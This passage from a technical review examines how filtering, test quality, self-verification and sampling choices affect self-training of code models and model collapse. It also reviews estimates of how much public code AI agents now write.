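Song and colleagues also made a filter unreliable by reversing some of its decisions at random. With no reversals, the model solved 17 HumanEval problems after five rounds. With 5%, 10% and 20% of decisions reversed, it solved 3, 13 and 19, respectively. On MBPP, the model kept 21% of its starting score with no reversals, and 11%, 12% and 5% at the same three reversal rates. Song and colleagues conclude that training is sensitive to the filter's accuracy, but not in a steady way.

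The test probably changed something besides the error rate. If a filter accepts 90% of programs, reversing 5% of its decisions should lower its acceptance rate to about 86%, but the reported rate is 54%.

### A strict filter produces gains

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared filters more carefully by keeping the number of examples fixed. The model's task was to write a complete project for the Godot video game engine from a one-paragraph brief. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 111 reference projects from ten kinds of game and tested it on 25 briefs from four other kinds.

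In each round, the model wrote eight projects for each training brief. The strict filter launched each project and accepted it only if the engine reported no errors. The lenient filter checked only that the engine could open the project and quit, which it often can even when a script is broken. Zhou and colleagues kept up to two different accepted projects per brief, added them to the reference projects and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the combined set.

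| Added to the reference projects | Test projects that launched cleanly | Briefs with a clean launch in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 84% |
| Strict filter, round 1 | 13.6% | 88% |
| Strict filter, round 2 | 30.9% | 100% |
| Strict filter, round 3 | 42.2% | 100% |
| Lenient filter, one round | 8.6% | 84% |
| Copies of reference projects | 5.6% | 84% |

Three more training runs gave similar results, with averages of 13.3%, 26.4% and 43.7% over the three rounds. The strict filter accepted 73 of the 888 projects in the first round. Removing duplicates and keeping at most two per brief left 67 for training. The lenient filter and the copies each supplied 67 for comparison. Of the 67 from the lenient filter, 54 did not launch cleanly.

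The copies made the model worse even though they all worked. They covered only 48 of the 111 training briefs and doubled the weight of those 48. Adding correct code is therefore not enough if it repeats what the training set already contains. When Zhou and colleagues used the same number of strictly filtered projects from a later, better model, the launch rate reached 22.4% instead of 13.6%.

The strict filter checked whether a project launched, which is also what the test measured, so the gain in launch rate overstates how much training improved the games. In a separate check, a judge read each brief and the project's code without knowing which model had written the code. The number of projects per 100 that both launched and followed the brief rose from 5.0 to 14.4, but the share of launched projects that followed the brief fell from 57% to 34%.

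The experiment also doesn't show that a strict filter prevents collapse, because there was no collapse with the lenient filter. Adding mostly broken projects didn't change the score. Unlike Song and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues kept the reference projects in every round and restarted from the original weights, so damage had less chance to build up.

### How much do wrong decisions cost?

Zhou and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on introductory contest problems from APPS, where tests check whether the answers are right. They lightly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, had it write eight programs for each of 1,500 problems and built three training sets of 1,300 programs each. The table gives results on 470 other problems, averaged over eight training runs.

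| Programs in the training set | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before self-training) | 20.4% | 41.5% |
| Passed every test | 25.5% | 44.8% |
| Passed at least half the tests, but not all | 22.5% | 41.0% |
| Could be parsed, but failed at least one test | 20.3% | 38.3% |

Training only on programs that failed left pass@1 almost unchanged but lowered pass@8 by about three points. With the strict filter, both scores rose, and a second round raised them again on a smaller set of 150 problems. However, eight attempts may be too few to reveal a loss of rare solutions, as they were in Strozzi's experiment.

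Zhou and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect programs in fixed proportions. Training on only correct programs raised pass@1 by 7.39 points. The gain was 3.59 points when half the programs were correct and 1.89 points when a quarter were, so it was almost exactly proportional to the share of correct programs.

Accepting wrong programs lowered pass@1 much more than rejecting correct ones. Replacing a quarter of the training set with failing programs lowered it by 1.58 points. Withholding three quarters of the correct programs for each problem lowered it by 0.03 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. In that test, the model had written 48 programs per problem, which left enough correct ones to fill the training set. With fewer attempts, rejecting correct programs could remove whole problems from the training set, usually the hardest ones.

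Generating more programs per problem helped only when the filter was strict. Going from 8 to 32 programs raised pass@1 by 1.62 points with the strict filter. With the filter that accepted partly correct programs, the gain was 0.31 points, which could be chance.

### When the tests are wrong

The APPS problems come with their own tests, but developers who generate new problems usually have a model write the tests too. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) had programming experts review such tests for 300 Python examples. The experts judged only 21% of the test sets correct and complete, and 54% correct but incomplete. Of the programs that failed the model-written tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts, so the model-written tests had probably filtered out many good programs.

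This may explain why Gureja and colleagues got better results from a looser filter. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on code from a stronger teacher, DeepSeek-V3. Accepting programs that passed 60–80% of the tests generally worked better than requiring 100%, but the benefit depended on the quality of the tests. On one difficult benchmark, lowering the threshold to 70% raised the score by about a point when the tests targeted edge cases and reduced it by half a point when they were simple.

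With test quality held constant, requiring the code to pass two tests instead of one raised average pass@1 by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. The stricter filters removed more of the hard problems, and in a separate experiment, training on a set weighted towards hard problems gave a score 6 points higher than training on one weighted towards easy problems.

Correct code still made better training data than incorrect code. When Gureja and colleagues trained one model on passing solutions and another on failing solutions to the same problems, the first scored 3 points higher.

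A model can also test its own code. In *SelfCodeAlign*, CodeQwen1.5-7B generated several answers to each task, along with tests for them. Fine-tuning it on answers that passed gave 65.2% on HumanEval+, compared with 61.6% for randomly chosen answers and 57.9% for answers that failed. All three scores were higher than the original model's 45.7%, probably because the original model had not yet learned to follow instructions and even faulty answers taught it the format.

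In *VERSE*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues extend this approach to tasks such as explaining code. Their method ranks a model's answers by how many of the model's own checks they pass and how many other answers behave the same way. They report an average improvement of 7.6% across several tasks. However, rewarding agreement can reinforce a mistake that many answers share.

### Can a model check code without running it?

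In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) trained Qwen3 models on answers that the same models had judged correct without running any code. The model first predicted the question from the answer and compared its prediction with the real question. It then checked the answer for factual or logical errors, and finally judged whether it was fully correct. An answer had to pass all three stages every time, and the training set included one accepted answer per question.

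The table gives pass@1 for Qwen3-4B on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems, after training on answers to some of 9,168 programming questions.

| Training data | August 2024 – January 2025 | January – April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.1% | 37.5% |
| Unfiltered answers | 43.0% | 36.4% |
| One answer per question, checked once | 46.4% | 39.4% |
| One answer per question, checked five times | 48.9% | 41.6% |
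| Eight answers per question, checked once | 46.2% | 39.2% |
| Eight answers per question, checked five times | 49.0% | 41.9% |

Repeating the checks helped more than writing extra answers, but the pattern was uneven. With four answers checked once, the model scored below its starting point on both sets. Lee and Liang trained with one random seed, so some of these differences could be chance. The full method also improved the 0.6B and 8B versions by about 2 and 5 points on average.

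Unfiltered answers only slightly harmed the model's programming but improved its scores in mathematics and science. Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which sharpens the distribution, while Zhang and colleagues used higher temperatures in the experiments where unchecked code helped Qwen models.

Repeated checks work best against errors that the model catches only some of the time. Suppose a single check accepts 95% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, and half of all answers are correct. After one check, 58% of the accepted answers are correct. If the checks were independent, requiring each answer to pass five of five would raise this to 82%. But if the model misunderstands a problem and accepts the same mistake every time, more checks won't remove it.

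Self-judgement worked better in Lee and Liang's experiments than in those of Song and colleagues, perhaps because the Qwen3 models are stronger and could reason about each answer before judging it. Lee and Liang don't report how many of the accepted programs would pass tests, so it isn't clear how accurate the judgements were. They also stopped after one round, so it's unknown whether a model's judgement would stay useful over further rounds of training on answers it had accepted.

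## Which ways of sampling and mixing training data preserve diversity?

A filter can only select from the programs a model writes. To keep rare solutions in a training set, developers have to get the model to write more of them, select them more often, or add code from other sources. Averaging checkpoints also preserves some variety, but it changes the model rather than the data.

### Describing one task in many ways

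Ordinary self-training prompts the model with one description of each task, which favours the methods that this wording suggests. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GiFT*, had the model produce many descriptions of each task by translating back and forth between words and code:

1. The model writes three programs from the original description, at a temperature of 1.
2. The software runs them and keeps one that passes every test. If none passes, it reuses the program from the previous round.
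3. The model describes that program in words.
4. The new description becomes the next prompt, and the cycle repeats up to twenty times.

The correct programs then go into the training set, paired with the original description. The model learns to answer the original wording with programs it might otherwise write only for other wordings. The method imitates Gibbs sampling, a statistical technique that samples combinations of two variables by drawing each in turn while holding the other fixed.

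Li and colleagues justify the method with a standard formula for variance, in which c is a program and d a description:

Var(c) = E[Var(c | d)] + Var(E[c | d])

The total variance among programs is the average variance among programs written from the same description plus the variance between descriptions, which cannot be negative. Suppose one description leads to a loop 90% of the time and another 30% of the time. If a loop counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the variances are 0.09 and 0.21, which average 0.15. An equal mix of the two descriptions gives a loop 60% of the time and a variance of 0.24. The extra 0.09 is the variance between the descriptions.

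However, the formula compares the mix with the average description, while ordinary self-training uses one particular description. If the model wrote a loop half the time from the original description (a variance of 0.25) and 90% of the time from the new one, mixing the two equally would lower the variance to 0.21. This could happen because a description based on a finished program may reveal the program's method.

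GiFT then picks eight correct programs per task, so that easy tasks don't fill the training set. It favours programs that the model finds unexpected, giving each one a chance of selection proportional to

w(c) = exp(PPL(c)/T) / Σ exp(PPL(c′)/T)

PPL(c) is the program's perplexity given the original description, and the sum runs over the task's correct programs. T is a setting for this selection step, separate from the sampling temperature. Li and colleagues used T = 2, which makes a program with a perplexity of 2.2 1.65 times as likely to be picked as one with a perplexity of 1.2. If a task has fewer than eight correct programs, the software repeats some of them to reach eight. A hard task with one correct program contributes eight copies of it, which adds no variety on the tasks where variety would help the model most.

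### What GiFT improved

Li and colleagues ran three rounds of GiFT with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and CodeLlama-7B. They used four datasets: the introductory and interview problems from APPS+ (a cleaned-up version of APPS), MBPP+, and CodeInsight, which draws on Stack Overflow questions. They compared GiFT with ordinary rejection sampling, in which the model writes 60 programs from the original description and trains on correct ones.

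GiFT reached a higher pass@1 than rejection sampling on all four datasets with both models. Li and colleagues describe the gains as generally larger on the harder APPS+ problems, but they plot the scores without listing them. The introductory APPS+ test has only 90 problems, so each accounts for 1.1 points of the score, though they repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

GiFT had an advantage in the main comparison because it could also select from the programs that rejection sampling had produced. This roughly doubled the number of programs the model wrote for each task. With DeepSeek-Coder, GiFT still beat rejection sampling when it couldn't select from those programs.

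Asking the model to reword the original description was less effective than GiFT because the reworded versions often contained errors. On MBPP+, 53.7% of programs written from the original descriptions passed the tests, compared with 24.6% of those written from reworded ones. GiFT's pass rate was at least 24.1% even though at most one program in every three was counted as correct, which implies that about 72% of its rounds produced a correct program.

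Li and colleagues measured diversity directly, but only in the training data, for one model and one dataset. They calculated BLEU, a measure of word overlap, between pairs of programs that DeepSeek-Coder wrote for the same MBPP+ task. GiFT's programs overlapped less than those from rejection sampling. The rejection-sampling programs also grew more alike between the second and third rounds, while GiFT's did not. Programs written from different descriptions should overlap less even if the model has not changed, so the lower overlap does not show that the trained model gives more varied answers to one prompt. Pass@k at large k would have been a better test, but Li and colleagues report only pass@1.

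### When do unusual programs make good training data?

Li and colleagues also tried the opposite selection rule, favouring programs with low perplexity. The model trained this way improved faster at first, but from the third round it was behind the model trained on more unusual programs. They suspect that common programs reinforce what the model already knows at the expense of rarer knowledge. If so, an experiment that stops after one round could lead researchers to choose the wrong rule.

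They found that T = 5 worked even better than T = 2 and took this as support for choosing more unusual programs. But in their formula, a larger T makes the weights more equal. At T = 5, a program with a perplexity of 2.2 is only 1.22 times as likely to be picked as one with a perplexity of 1.2. Either a weaker preference for unusual programs worked better or their software used a different formula, so the best strength for the preference is uncertain.

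Unusual examples are riskier when no tests have removed the broken ones. Lei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *QAQ*, studied this problem in about 310,000 model-written coding questions and answers. Some of the questions used invented terms, such as a "gritty sulla matrix", and others had nothing to do with their answers. Lei and colleagues scored each pair by how much the answer helps a model predict the question:

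score = log PPL(question) − log PPL(question | answer)

If a question has a perplexity of 20 by itself and 5 after the model has seen the answer, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. A low score suggests the question and answer don't match, and a very high score can mean the answer merely repeats the question. Lei and colleagues ranked the examples within groups of similarly predictable questions, then fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on different quarters of the data. The table gives pass@1 in per cent.

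| Training examples | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72.6 | 59.5 |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | 67.7 | 54.8 |
| Quarter just above the median | 72.6 | 58.5 |
| Highest-scoring quarter | 70.1 | 57.1 |
| Random quarter | 69.5 | 57.7 |
| Quarter whose questions helped least in predicting the answers | 66.5 | 54.8 |

The quarter of the data scoring just above the median nearly matched the full dataset, while the lowest- and highest-scoring quarters did worse. The evidence against the lowest-scoring quarter is stronger because it also did clearly worse than a random quarter. The highest-scoring quarter did about as well as a random one and trailed the best quarter by four problems on HumanEval+ and five on MBPP+.

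The last row comes from an existing selection method that favours answers that remain hard for the model to predict even given the question. GiFT has a similar preference, but the existing method produced the worst HumanEval+ score in the table, probably because it can't distinguish unusual solutions from wrong ones, whereas GiFT first removes programs that fail tests. Lei and colleagues measured accuracy with greedy decoding, so their results don't show which quarter produced the model with the most varied output.

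### Replacing old data or adding to it

Developers can either replace the data from earlier rounds with new samples or add the new samples to it. Keeping the old data limits random drift, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the whole. It also slows the sharpening caused by low-temperature sampling, but doesn't stop it.

The table illustrates this with the four methods used earlier, which start with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. It gives the expected share of the starting diversity left after five rounds if each model exactly copies the frequencies in its training data. The drift column is calculated from a starting set of 20 programs, and the last column ignores sampling error.

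| Old data | Random drift at temperature 1 | Sampling at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced each round | 77% | 2% |
| Kept, with equal batches added | 98% | 66% |
| Kept, with each new batch as large as all earlier data | 98% | 39% |

If all batches were the same size, drift would remove at most about 3% of the diversity, no matter how many rounds followed. But sharpening would continue indefinitely, because the original data would make up a smaller and smaller share of the total.

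The worst predictions of model collapse assume that each model's output replaces the earlier training data, which Schaeffer and colleagues consider unrealistic for pretraining. In the experiments and proofs they cite, a model's average error on real data stays bounded when new data is added to the old, in some cases even as the share of human data falls towards zero. Error also seems to level off when data accumulates but each model trains on only a sample of it, though Schaeffer and colleagues know of no proof of this.

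The best answer to this argument is that a model's average error can stay bounded while the model gets worse at rare cases and loses much of its diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how accumulating data affects other kinds of collapse, such as the loss of rare cases. A bounded error can also be large. In an image-generation experiment they discuss, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group of researchers called this collapse, while another saw it as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

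Some of the guarantees also require that the total amount of generated data grow no faster than linearly, as it does when batches stay roughly the same size. If batches keep getting larger, the old data offers less protection, as the last row of the table shows.

### Why didn't 5% fresh code help?

Song and colleagues tested whether a little outside data could stabilise their five-round loop. In each round, they replaced 250 of the 5,000 self-sampled training programs with fresh, verified code and filtered the rest by whether they ran. After five rounds, this model retained 0.180 of its starting score, while a model trained with the filter alone retained 0.247. The model trained with neither a filter nor fresh code retained the most, 0.364.

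This is weak evidence that fresh code does harm. If the starting score was 61 of 164 problems, as it was for Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval+, the gap between 0.247 and 0.180 is about four problems. Song and colleagues don't name the model or the benchmark, and the three results may not come from the same model. In the fresh-code version, 89.8% of programs ran, which matches their figure for Qwen2.5-Coder with a compile filter. But without a filter, that model retained only about 0.11 of its HumanEval score and 0.12 of its MBPP score, so the 0.364 probably comes from another model.

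Still, so small a share probably helps little, because the other 95% of the examples continue to reinforce the model's existing habits and the fine-tuning loss gives the fresh programs no extra weight. If the four-method model above trains on new samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7 in every round, adding 5% fresh data with the original mix of methods prevents complete collapse, but the model settles at only 8% of its starting diversity. It would keep 35% with 20% fresh data and 78% with 50%.

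Another problem is that 250 programs spread across many kinds of task would include most rare methods only once or not at all. The model could also memorise the programs instead of generalising from them if it trains on them several times.

Fresh data may also have been the wrong remedy. A few hundred correct programs would not fix a decline caused mainly by over-training or by a mismatch between the training programs and the benchmarks. Testing shares of 20%, 50% and 100% with the same number of training steps would help show whether the share was too small or the training recipe caused the decline. A larger share did help in the rewriting experiments by Gupta and colleagues, where adding 20% raw code restored most of the lost MBPP score.

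### Using several source models

Another option is to collect data from several models, in the hope that they have different tendencies. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested this with general questions and answers rather than code. They started with about 15,000 human-written answers and had language models answer the same questions. In one version of the dataset, a single Llama model wrote all the generated answers, while in another, four models from different developers each wrote some of them. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on each version.

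The researchers used the original Llama models to measure the perplexity of the fine-tuned models' output. The source models in this table were about the same size as the model being trained.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Answers from one Llama model | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Answers from four models | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| Human answers | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Training on answers from a single model made the output more predictable, while training on answers from four models made it slightly less predictable. Human answers had a far larger effect. As in the experiment by Evertz and colleagues, higher perplexity means that the output has moved away from the original model's, which doesn't necessarily make it more varied. But Schaffelder and Gatt found that models trained on answers from four sources predicted unseen human text better than models trained on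 one.

In this comparison, the single source was a Llama model, so each model in the table learned from its own answers, while the four-source version added answers from other developers' models. The benefit could therefore come from using several sources or from using a different one. Training Llama on answers from Qwen alone would separate these explanations. For code, the experiment would also need tests, because a wider range of sources could introduce a wider range of bugs.

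### How much public code do machines write?

Much of the code used for pretraining comes from public repositories, so the share of that code written by models affects how closely future training will resemble replacing human-written code with model output. Estimates of this share vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained a classifier to detect AI-written code, using human-written Python functions from 2018 and AI-generated functions that did much the same things. It estimates that by the end of 2024, AI wrote more than 30% of new Python functions by GitHub users in the United States, and 23–24% in Germany and France.

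Other counts rely on visible signs, such as an AI agent listed as a co-author, so they miss code that a programmer copies from a chatbot or submits without a label. AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) attributes about 5% of public commits (saved changes) on GitHub in March 2026 to AI tools. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found that, across a million important open-source repositories, the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) with an AI co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents, found signs of an agent in 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests around the start of December.

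GitHub's own figure is much higher. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the site's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. The number of such requests rose about sixfold to 110 million. GitHub may be able to identify agents that leave no public trace, and its count may include private projects, which outside researchers can't see.

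These figures all describe new code, but a training set can also include older code. If one year added as much code as all previous years together, and models wrote 40% of the new code, they would have written at least 20% of the total. Data would still be accumulating, but much faster than the steady growth that some of the guarantees assume. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports a sixfold increase in monthly commits in a single year.

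Public code also differs from the output of an unfiltered self-training loop because people often edit, test or reject an agent's work before it becomes part of a project, and because several companies' models contribute. However, Claude Code accounts for 83% of the commits and pull requests that Amplifying could attribute to an agent. That figure omits unlabelled work and uses different units for different agents.

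Developers can limit repetition by filtering public code before training on it. For *Seed-Coder* (2025), ByteDance Seed removed duplicate and near-duplicate files and those with syntax errors, which cut the raw GitHub data by about 98%. It also excluded auto-generated code, which often contains repetitive blocks. That rule seems to target conventional code generators, and it may miss agent-written code that looks like ordinary programming.

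A language model then rated about 222,000 of the remaining files for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability, and the developers trained a smaller model on those ratings to score the rest. They discarded only the lowest-scoring 10% or so, to preserve variety. A stricter cut-off could favour the tidy, well-commented style that language models tend to produce, even if people had written most of the original code.
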